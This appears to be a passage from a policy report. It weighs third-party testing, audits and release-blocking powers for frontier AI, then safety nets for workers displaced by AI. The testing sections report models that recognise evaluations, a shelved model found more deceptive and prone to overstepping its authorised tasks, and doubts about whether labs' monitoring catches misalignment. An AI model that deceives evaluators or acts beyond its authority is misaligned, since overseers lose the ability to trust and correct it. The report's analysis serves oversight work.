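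These policies differ in how easily a government can undo them. It can stop funding evaluators next year, but it needs a new law to drop a testing requirement, and by then an auditing industry may be lobbying to keep it. A power to block releases is riskier still, because companies and politicians will try to use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

### From a threat to a decision

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model would help criminals with little training break into hospital networks. With invented numbers, the evaluation might go as follows:

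1. The testers describe the threat: who the attackers are, what they can already do and where they get stuck. Help with a step that attackers already manage matters little.
2. Before anyone sees a result, the developer commits to a threshold. Here it will add safeguards if the model raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points.
3. The testers build a stand-in for the hospital, a practice network with no connection to the internet.
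4. They draw out as much of the model's ability as they can. They give it tools and time, and use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because a real attacker may find a way round the refusals.
5. They compare the results with a baseline. Sixty volunteers try to break in, half of them with the model's help. Three of the 30 without it succeed, against 12 of the 30 with it, so the success rate rises from 10% to 40%.
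6. They repeat the exercise with the version customers would get, to see whether its refusals and the company's monitoring would stop an attacker.
7. Someone decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first, offer it only to selected defenders or hold it back.

A rise of 30 points is inconclusive with so few volunteers, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 50 points and includes the threshold of 15. Four times as many volunteers would halve the interval and probably settle the question, but recruiting them could delay the release by weeks. Whoever decides therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results. Anthropic followed a cautious rule in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

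Success on a test shows that a model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools. Tests for misalignment are even harder to trust because they measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during one is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### How much a pass is worth

Let $b$ be the share of new models that are dangerous, $s$ the share of dangerous models that a test catches, and $f$ the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

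$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary models, 50 of them dangerous, and to two tests that each wrongly flag 10% of safe models.

| | Test catches 70% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 35 | 10 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 15 | 40 |
| Safe models that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
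| Chance of danger after a pass | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 27% | 9.5% |

Passing the better test lowers the estimated risk from 5% to 1.7%, while passing the weaker one lowers it only to 4.5%. The two certificates might still look the same to a customer or a minister.

Such certificates can do harm if they make people less careful. Suppose a regulator blocks every model that fails. With the weaker test, 40 dangerous models reach the public instead of 50. If companies and customers then become careless enough to make each of those models over 25% more likely to cause a disaster, the public would have been safer without the test. With the better test, only 15 get through, so carelessness would have to more than triple each model's chance of causing a disaster before the test did net harm.

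The same numbers matter if a regulator can block releases. Either test would block 95 safe models. The better test would block fewer than three safe models for every dangerous one it stopped, while the weaker test would block more than nine. A regulator that blocks releases based on weak tests will soon lose most of its support.

A second evaluator helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first, so one that uses the same methods adds very little. If a model passed two independent tests, each as good as the better test, the chance that it was dangerous would be 0.6%, but the two tests together would wrongly stop 19% of safe models. A pass also becomes less reassuring as models improve. If 20% of new models were dangerous, a model that passed the better test would still have a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, which is higher than the 5% risk of an untested model in the original example.

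### Anthropic's testing proposal

Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 partly to gather evidence for more precise rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought that evidence had arrived. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and he expected biological risks soon, and perhaps risks from AI acting on its own not long after. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Aviation regulators test aircraft and can ground them, and he wants regulators to have similar powers over models. If AI comes to resemble nuclear weapons material, he thinks governments may need stricter rules, but he would not write those yet.

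The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would place the duties on developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to report the theft of a model even if nobody got hurt, which current state laws do not require.

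Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's main claims. It could criticise the developer freely as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets.

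Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases, and that the industry pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on one client. These are good ideas, but they are only options for policymakers to explore, and the basic requirement would let a company choose its own evaluator.

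The framework offers options for giving an agency the power to block releases. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could impose fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court, require it to treat all developers alike, and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk.

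That last restriction would protect companies from an arbitrary regulator, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. Another weakness is that the framework doesn't clearly require a developer to wait for the outside review before a release. That review follows the developer's risk report, which would come every six months at first.

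OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, including the organisations that would do the assessing. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further than either company and proposes that every frontier model need a licence, based on an independent audit. Approval would be automatic a set time after the developer submitted its audit, as in American merger review. This deadline would protect developers from a slow regulator, but if the agency were badly short of staff, it would end up licensing models that no official had examined.

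### Cost, knowledge and favour to incumbents

Clark warned in 2025 that mandatory testing would be costly and would slow development. The fees probably matter less than the delay. A hypothetical $10 million outside evaluation would equal 1% of a $1 billion annual research budget. If review delayed every model by a month, customers would always be one month behind, but the gap would not grow. Queues at busy evaluators and false alarms would do more harm, because they could keep a safe and useful model from the public for much longer than a month.

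Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well, and that the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy adds to his worry. He thinks that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort of complying is likely to go to things that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own list much faster than a legislature can revise a law.

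House Speaker Mike Johnson already describes the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI as "rendered obsolete", partly by technological progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). To allow for such change, Anthropic proposes a law that names four risks, leaves the choice of tests to developers and evaluators, and has an agency review at least once a year which developers it covers. This deals with outdated tests better than with a new kind of danger, since legislators might have to add a fifth risk themselves.

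The complaint about incumbents has some force because Anthropic is one. But its thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups, so the direct burden would fall on the largest companies. The exemption also leaves a gap that will widen as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Anthropic suggests eventually basing the threshold on capabilities instead of compute, but somebody would have to test a model to learn whether it crosses that threshold. The least bad compromise would probably be a short, cheap screening test for many developers, with a full evaluation only for models that score highly.

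Political favouritism is a greater danger than cost, and the United States may already have a version of the problem. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system in which officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as Newsday reported. By August the advocacy group ARI (2026) was complaining that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In September a coalition letter from ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish the system's confidential rules. If ARI's description is right, the government can block releases without the safeguards that Anthropic proposes. Companies can't correct faults that officials won't identify, and the public can't tell whether officials are protecting it or favouring particular companies. Evaluators have good reasons to keep their test questions secret, but those reasons don't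 apply to the standard for passing.

### Illinois's law and the White House accord

An evaluation examines a model, whereas an audit examines a company, usually to check whether it has kept its promises or obeyed the law. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Its thresholds match those in California and New York.

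The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company must show the auditor whatever the audit reasonably requires, but it can require the auditor to read documents on company premises or take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

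The audit mainly checks compliance. Auditors must say whether the company followed the law, including its own published safety framework, and assess its internal controls, but they do not have to test a model. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass easily, just as it could comply with SB 53. A bad audit does not stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

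The White House accord of September 2026 is wider in one respect, because it covers how models behave. Six companies promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to study the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Duball found no mechanism for enforcing the accord.

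In December, each company agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, which could let good auditors influence the standards, or let companies choose auditors who won't object.

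Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence means. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

| | SB 315 | White House accord | Anthropic's proposal |
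|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | State law | Voluntary | Proposed federal law |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | Whether the company's controls work | Models, safeguards and the company's risk assessment |
| Independence | No financial interest, and no payment by result | Undefined | No financial interest or major conflict, with possible licensing |
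| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No stated duty | Published review by the evaluator |
| Start | 2028 | Hiring by 31 December 2026 | Within six months of enactment |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Possibly, through an agency or a court |

Illinois's modest approach is typical of the state bills that pass. CSIS finds that the strictest bills failed and that those that succeeded were close to existing industry practice. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes sections on independent verification and on the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Duball describes Congress as deadlocked.

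Every version needs qualified people to do the work. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* treats the roughly year and a half between the Illinois law's passage and the first audits as time to train auditors. Under the dates agreed in December, the accord's six companies have less than a month to hire auditors from the same small pool. The expected shortage is the practical argument for funding evaluators before requiring tests. Anthropic's *Policy* also calls for sustained investment in evaluators, although the company already submits models to American and British government testers before release.

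### What testing has achieved so far

Tests have already changed a major company's plans. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Reuters also reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. According to Rugaber and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

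OpenAI stopped without any law requiring it to, which shows that a company can act on a bad result even when doing so hurts its own interests. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, so outsiders can't tell how close other models came to failing. The company seems to have been less careful earlier in the year. Duball cites a New York Times report that executives had pressed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. A legal requirement would matter most when a company is in a hurry.

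METR's October 2026 review is the best example of what an outsider can add. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

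METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The difference matters because reassurance based on AI's limited ability expires as that ability grows. METR's 20 October report described the situation in July, and three weeks later Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. At twice the historical pace, three months brings as much progress as six used to. An annual audit, like the one in Illinois, could therefore describe a company that has since changed substantially.

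Some evaluators now work inside the companies, which should shorten the delay. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

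These evaluators are in a weaker position than bank examiners, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, while a bank can't turn its examiners away. An evaluator who knows this may soften a report without being asked. METR's review was not soft. But because METR works for both companies, a blind spot in its methods could affect both. A law could set the terms of access and leave the daily work with the same people.

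### Tests at release can come too late

Testing at release makes sense for misuse, because most attackers can't use a model until its developer offers it, publishes it or has it stolen. Testers can also measure the relevant abilities fairly directly, so a capability test is probably closer to the better test in the table than to the weaker one. If a model fails, a regulator can have the company offer it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. These measures don't affect models that people have already downloaded. Over a long timeline, more of the dangerous models will come from developers too small for the rules to cover.

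Checking for misalignment only at release is often too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so testing can itself cause harm if the company doesn't contain it. A rule that blocks only releases would also leave the developer free to use the model for its own research, where a system with unintended goals could do the most damage. Anthropic's proposal would partly address this by requiring risk reports to cover substantially riskier models that a company uses internally. Outside testers would need to examine such a model before it gets broad access to the company's code and computers. Amodei's later idea of a waiting period before internal use would leave time for that.

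False assurance is also most dangerous here. Nobody knows what share of misaligned models the current tests catch, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest the share may be low. Evaluators could estimate that share by training some models to have hidden goals and checking how many the tests find, though models that acquire such goals by accident may be harder to catch. Until the tests prove more reliable, a fail should count for much more than a pass, and a company whose model passes should keep all its other precautions.

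Tests reveal little about most structural risks. A model can pass every one and still put millions of people out of work or make one company too powerful. Tests of automated research are a partial exception, because they could show that a developer was about to pull far ahead of its rivals. Requiring every frontier developer to run tests also reduces the competitive pressure to skip them. Giving an agency the power to block models could backfire, because a few officials would decide which companies may sell the most powerful ones. Over ten or twenty years, even an honest agency may come to favour the companies it knows best.

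### Verdict for the six cases

Funding evaluators is close to a no-regret policy, and both required tests and the power to block depend on it. Required tests are worth having in most cases, provided they cover internal models and nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. The power to block is worth having only if the tests are fairly accurate and the law limits how officials may use it. If transformative AI might arrive in 2027, waiting for perfect tests would be a mistake, so legislators could grant a narrow power now, with court review and an expiry date.

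| | Funding evaluators | Requiring tests | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, misuse | Helps. Testers can warn defenders before a release. | Helps a good deal if the law takes effect in time. The Illinois audits start too late. | Helps by giving defenders extra months, especially if they can use the model first. |
| Short timelines, misalignment | Helps. Outsiders can find weaknesses in companies' own risk assessments. | Helps if tests cover internal models. If they cover only releases, false assurance may outweigh the benefit. | Helps little, since the developer can still use the model internally. |
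| Short timelines, structural risk | Helps a little by showing how far AI has automated research. | Helps a little by reducing the pressure to skip tests. | May backfire if officials favour some companies in the critical years. |
| Long timelines, misuse | Helps. Testers can follow dangerous abilities as they spread to cheaper models. | Helps less over time, unless smaller developers face at least a screening test. | Helps less over time, as more dangerous models come from developers outside the rules. |
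| Long timelines, misalignment | Helps a good deal. Researchers have years to build better tests. | Helps if evaluators can change the tests as methods change. | Helps if the tests become accurate. Otherwise it mostly stops safe models. |
| Long timelines, structural risk | Helps very little, but does no harm. | Does slight harm if the cost spreads to newcomers. | Backfires if it protects incumbents or becomes a political weapon. |

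## Safety nets for workers

An accountant who loses her job to a cheaper AI model suffers a purely structural harm. Governments have five main ways to support her:

- Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's old wage while she looks for another job, in most American states for up to 26 weeks. It reaches people who have recently lost a job, but not graduates who never found one, and usually not the self-employed.
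- Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who takes a worse job. If she goes from $60,000 a year to $40,000 and the scheme covers half the gap, she gets $10,000 a year, usually for about two years. She gets nothing until she finds work.
- Retraining programmes pay for courses, and sometimes for living costs during them. They help only if employers want the new skill.
- A universal income pays every adult the same amount, whether or not they work.
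- A public wealth fund owns shares, possibly in AI companies, and passes the returns to citizens or the treasury. A related proposal gives each person an investment account.

A universal payment of $12,000 a year to America's 260 million adults would cost about $3.1 trillion, roughly a tenth of national output. Paying $10,000 to each of one million displaced workers would cost $10 billion, less than a three-hundredth as much. Taxes could recover some of the universal payment from people who don't need it, but a targeted payment would still be far cheaper while most people have jobs. The difficulty with targeting is deciding who qualifies.

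### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compared age groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

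It is harder to say whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. On the other hand, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the researchers, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal.

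French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. A second Journal du Net article, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

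In Canada, by contrast, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The agency later found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

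The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. That seems right, but the evidence already shows a gap in the usual safety net. The American and French data show fewer young people being hired, not more layoffs, and someone who never gets a first job usually has no claim to unemployment insurance or wage insurance.

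It is better to support people who are out of work, whatever the reason, than only those who lost their jobs to AI. If economists with millions of payroll records can't tell which job losses AI caused, a caseworker probably can't either, and a benefit that depended on the cause would lead to frequent disputes.

### What trials of support have found

Three cash programs had only small effects on how much people worked, though the usual worry about such payments is that people will stop working. From 2020 to 2023 the research group OpenResearch, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without requiring them to look for a job, and in the second year they worked about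 six days more than people on ordinary benefits. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and economists have found no effect on total employment, though more people work part-time.

So modest payments don't seem to make many people give up work. But the American and Finnish trials were small and temporary, and Alaska's dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars. None of them shows how a full living income for everyone would affect wages, prices and taxes.

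The evidence on wage insurance is mixed. One American scheme covered workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Researchers compared people just above and just below that age, and found that eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more over the following years. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites this as evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but finds studies from Canada and Germany less encouraging. The Canadian trial, in the 1990s, offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they soon found a new full-time job. The offer only slightly raised the number who did.

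Retraining has often disappointed. In a large trial of America's main federal programme, career counselling and help with job searches raised earnings modestly, but access to funded training added nothing within 30 months. Short courses designed with particular employers have done better, raising earnings by more than 10% in several trials. But their providers screen applicants, and mostly move low-paid workers into jobs in strong demand. Nobody knows whether such courses would work for a 50-year-old lawyer, or for anyone if AI could do the new job before the course ended.

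### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic has twice sorted economic policies by how severe the disruption from AI becomes. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) grouped nine ideas, mostly from outside researchers, without endorsing them all. The June 2026 framework contains the company's own recommendations and uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Disruption | Ideas from October 2025 | Framework of June 2026 |
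|---|---|---|
| Small, or about 5% unemployment | Training grants, tax breaks for retraining, closing tax loopholes, faster permits for data centres and power | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping workers, easier licensing, better job matching |
| Moderate, or about 10% unemployment | Adjustment assistance for displaced workers, taxes on computing or on AI output | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, basic payments for people without other benefits |
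| Severe, or unemployment above historical peaks | Public wealth funds, value-added taxes, a low tax on business wealth | Still longer benefits moving towards a common minimum, more public jobs in care and teaching. Universal income, wealth funds and new taxes are candidates for study |

The investment accounts come first because they need time to grow. If they earned 7% a year, for example, a $5,000 account would be worth about $6,100 after three years and $13,800 after fifteen. The accounts could help if AI replaces most work in 2041, but they would do almost nothing for someone who loses her job in 2028. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the accounts must come with income support.

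The framework also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for human work. Wage insurance and tax credits for employers make sense if new jobs will appear. If they won't, these measures could make matters worse by tying income more closely to employment, so Anthropic expects to phase some of them out.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September, Anthropic's economists quantified a range of AI's possible economic effects in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Their model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Users choose how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them. In the model, workers who lose "cognitive" jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) look for new ones, often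 in occupations that AI doesn't affect, such as construction. Changing occupation takes time, and the delay causes unemployment.

| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
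| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The scenarios have no probabilities attached. When the economists surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model, the median result was close to the "substantial" scenario.

In the extreme scenario, AI makes the economy much larger, but nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

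*Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports Jack Clark's suggestion that faster growth would bring a tax windfall to help displaced workers. As a rough check using the scenario's figures, suppose the government takes 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income, which are invented rates. Without AI, it collects 21% of GDP. In the extreme scenario, it collects 19.5% of a GDP that is a third larger, which is 23% more money. But the extra revenue comes to less than 4% of GDP, under half of the transfer, so governments would still need new taxes or higher rates on capital.

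Compensation could also be much harder to afford. In the model, GDP rises by only 7.2% if AI replaces many workers but raises productivity only moderately, and the supply of capital is slow to expand. Holding cognitive workers' income steady would then take 84% of that gain.

### Doubts about the scenarios

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. According to Nolan, Moll thinks such growth needs five things at once: unusually fast adoption, continued spending on whatever AI makes cheap, enough demand for all the new output, no major cyber incident that destroys trust, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model also thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data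 already show.

The model's simplifications make its scenarios too mild. It excludes robots that could do physical work and the fall in spending when people lose their incomes, which could cause more layoffs. In the model, a displaced manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but in reality she would probably start near the bottom. The extreme scenario may be unlikely, but if it happens, it may be worse for workers than the model's estimates.

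Anthropic sells the technology that might replace these workers, and a plan to compensate them makes that technology easier to defend. Its 2025 list placed faster permits for AI infrastructure among the policies for nearly all scenarios, and taxes on computing and AI output in the moderate group. The 2026 framework mentions those taxes only as candidates for the most severe tier, in which unemployment would have passed its historical peaks. Anthropic did say that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would cut its revenue, and a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have published a scenario with 18% unemployment among office workers. But governments should not let the companies that would pay a tax decide when it starts.

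### Payments that start automatically

A government that ties support for workers to the unemployment rate doesn't need to predict when AI will disrupt jobs. Suppose a law sets unemployment benefits at 26 weeks in normal times, 52 weeks once unemployment passes 6% and 78 weeks once it passes 9%. The extra weeks would begin when AI pushed unemployment past those levels, whether in 2028 or 2038. If it never did, the government would have spent extra money only on the system for extending benefits.

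The cost of income support rises with the number of people AI leaves unemployed. In a labour force of 170 million, the substantial scenario means about 1.4 million more unemployed people than without AI, and the extreme scenario about 14 million. At $10,000 each, support would cost about $14 billion in the substantial scenario and $140 billion in the extreme one. Sarma and colleagues accept that labour policy can wait for observed effects. Waiting is riskier for biological safeguards, because a late response to an epidemic usually does more permanent damage than late income support.

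However, the choice of indicator matters a great deal. The extreme scenario assumes employers are fairly slow to cut pay. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust freely, cognitive wages fell by 42% but total unemployment was only 3.1%, lower than without AI. In that case, a law that tied payments to unemployment alone would never pay out. Even in the substantial scenario, unemployment stays below the 5% baseline in Anthropic's lowest tier. The framework also recommends tracking wages, labour-force participation and labour's share of income. A good law would allow any of several indicators to trigger payments, although labour's share would need careful definition. The model starts from 60%, whereas Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026.

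Since 1970, America's Extended Benefits programme has added weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, but the standard rule also requires the unemployment rate to be at least 20% above its average in the same months of the previous two years. If AI pushed unemployment to 12% and kept it there, the rate would eventually fail this test, and the extra weeks would end while people were still out of work. Congress could fix this by removing the comparison with earlier years.

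The most urgent task is to improve the systems that deliver benefits. When the pandemic began in 2020, lawmakers considered replacing workers' lost wages in full, but many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate the individual amounts. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Most recipients got more than their old pay, while other people waited months for a first payment. Government auditors later estimated that fraud had cost over $100 billion. AI makes it easier to fake an identity, so a hastily built payment system would be even more vulnerable to fraud now. Anthropic recommends faster processing, identity checks that work across states, and a small government unit to track AI's effects on each industry. These measures are cheap compared with the payments, and they would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

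### Would secure incomes make a slowdown easier?

Safety nets do little directly against misuse or misalignment. They might help indirectly if people with secure incomes were more willing to accept slower AI development, because such people would depend less on the growth expected from AI.

A generous safety net seems at least as likely to weaken support for slowing AI as to strengthen it. About three-quarters of American adults fear that AI will eliminate jobs, according to an average of polls in Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). That fear is a reason to support a slowdown, and a safety net might ease it. In 1962, the United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supports workers who lose jobs to imports, partly to win support for lower tariffs. Compensation in that case made a disruptive change easier to accept.

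The claim that safety nets make it easier to slow AI development is more convincing when limited to workers who would lose their jobs in a slowdown. Unemployment insurance would support the electricians who build data centres, for example, just as it supports accountants displaced by AI. This could remove one objection to a slowdown, but investors and companies would have the same reasons to oppose it. There seems to be no direct evidence either way, so this possible effect should count for little in judging safety nets.

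Anthropic says that if unemployment reached about 10%, it would support rules on how quickly firms replace workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. Such rules would slow the use of AI in the economy, but developers could still build more capable models and use them internally. The rules would therefore give workers time but do little about misalignment.

### How support could backfire

If AI never causes widespread job losses, a universal income would be the most expensive mistake. It would cost $3.1 trillion a year, and voters would resist its repeal. Retraining can also waste money when officials guess wrong about future jobs. For example, a government that paid people to become programmers ten years ago was training them for one of the occupations now most exposed to AI. Tax credits for employers that retain workers can keep unproductive firms in business.

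A public fund that owns shares in AI companies can discourage the government from regulating them. A government that relies on these companies' profits loses money whenever it slows them down, fines them or blocks a model. Citizens who receive the dividends directly have the same incentive to oppose regulation. The payments may also provide little security. A 10% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $100 billion, and paying out 4% of that each year would give every American adult about $15.

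Norway has faced a similar problem with oil. Its fund invests only abroad, and the government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund's value a year. A fund modeled on Norway's would own shares in thousands of companies around the world. It would still gain if AI raised the returns on capital everywhere, as in the extreme scenario, but its income would depend much less on any one developer. Such a fund is probably most valuable for countries like France and Canada, where workers could lose jobs to American AI companies that the government can't easily tax.

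Any large system of transfers also changes who holds power. People who live on a public payment can't strike as workers can, so they have less leverage if a government decides to cut it. In a world without much paid work, a universal income could prevent poverty but still leave most people dependent on whoever controls the state.

### Verdict for the six cases

Automatic unemployment insurance is worth having in almost any scenario, provided it responds to changes in wages as well as unemployment, covers people who can't find a first job, and has administrative systems that can deliver it. A universal income is worth designing now but adopting only if work becomes permanently scarce. Public investment funds suit scenarios in which advanced AI comes late, and they should own a broad range of shares.

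| | Automatic unemployment insurance | Wage insurance and retraining | Universal income | Public wealth funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, misuse | Helps a little by supporting people if an attack closes workplaces. | No real effect. | Helps a little after an attack, at enormous cost. | No real effect. |
| Short timelines, misalignment | Little effect, though it would soften job losses from a slowdown. | Little effect. | Little effect, and it competes for money and attention. | May backfire if the state comes to depend on AI profits. |
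| Short timelines, structural risk | Helps a good deal if the machinery exists in time. | Helps a little. New jobs may disappear before training ends. | Helps if most work disappears. Otherwise very wasteful. | Helps little, because the fund has no time to grow. |
| Long timelines, misuse | Helps a little, as above. | No real effect. | Poor value. | No real effect. |
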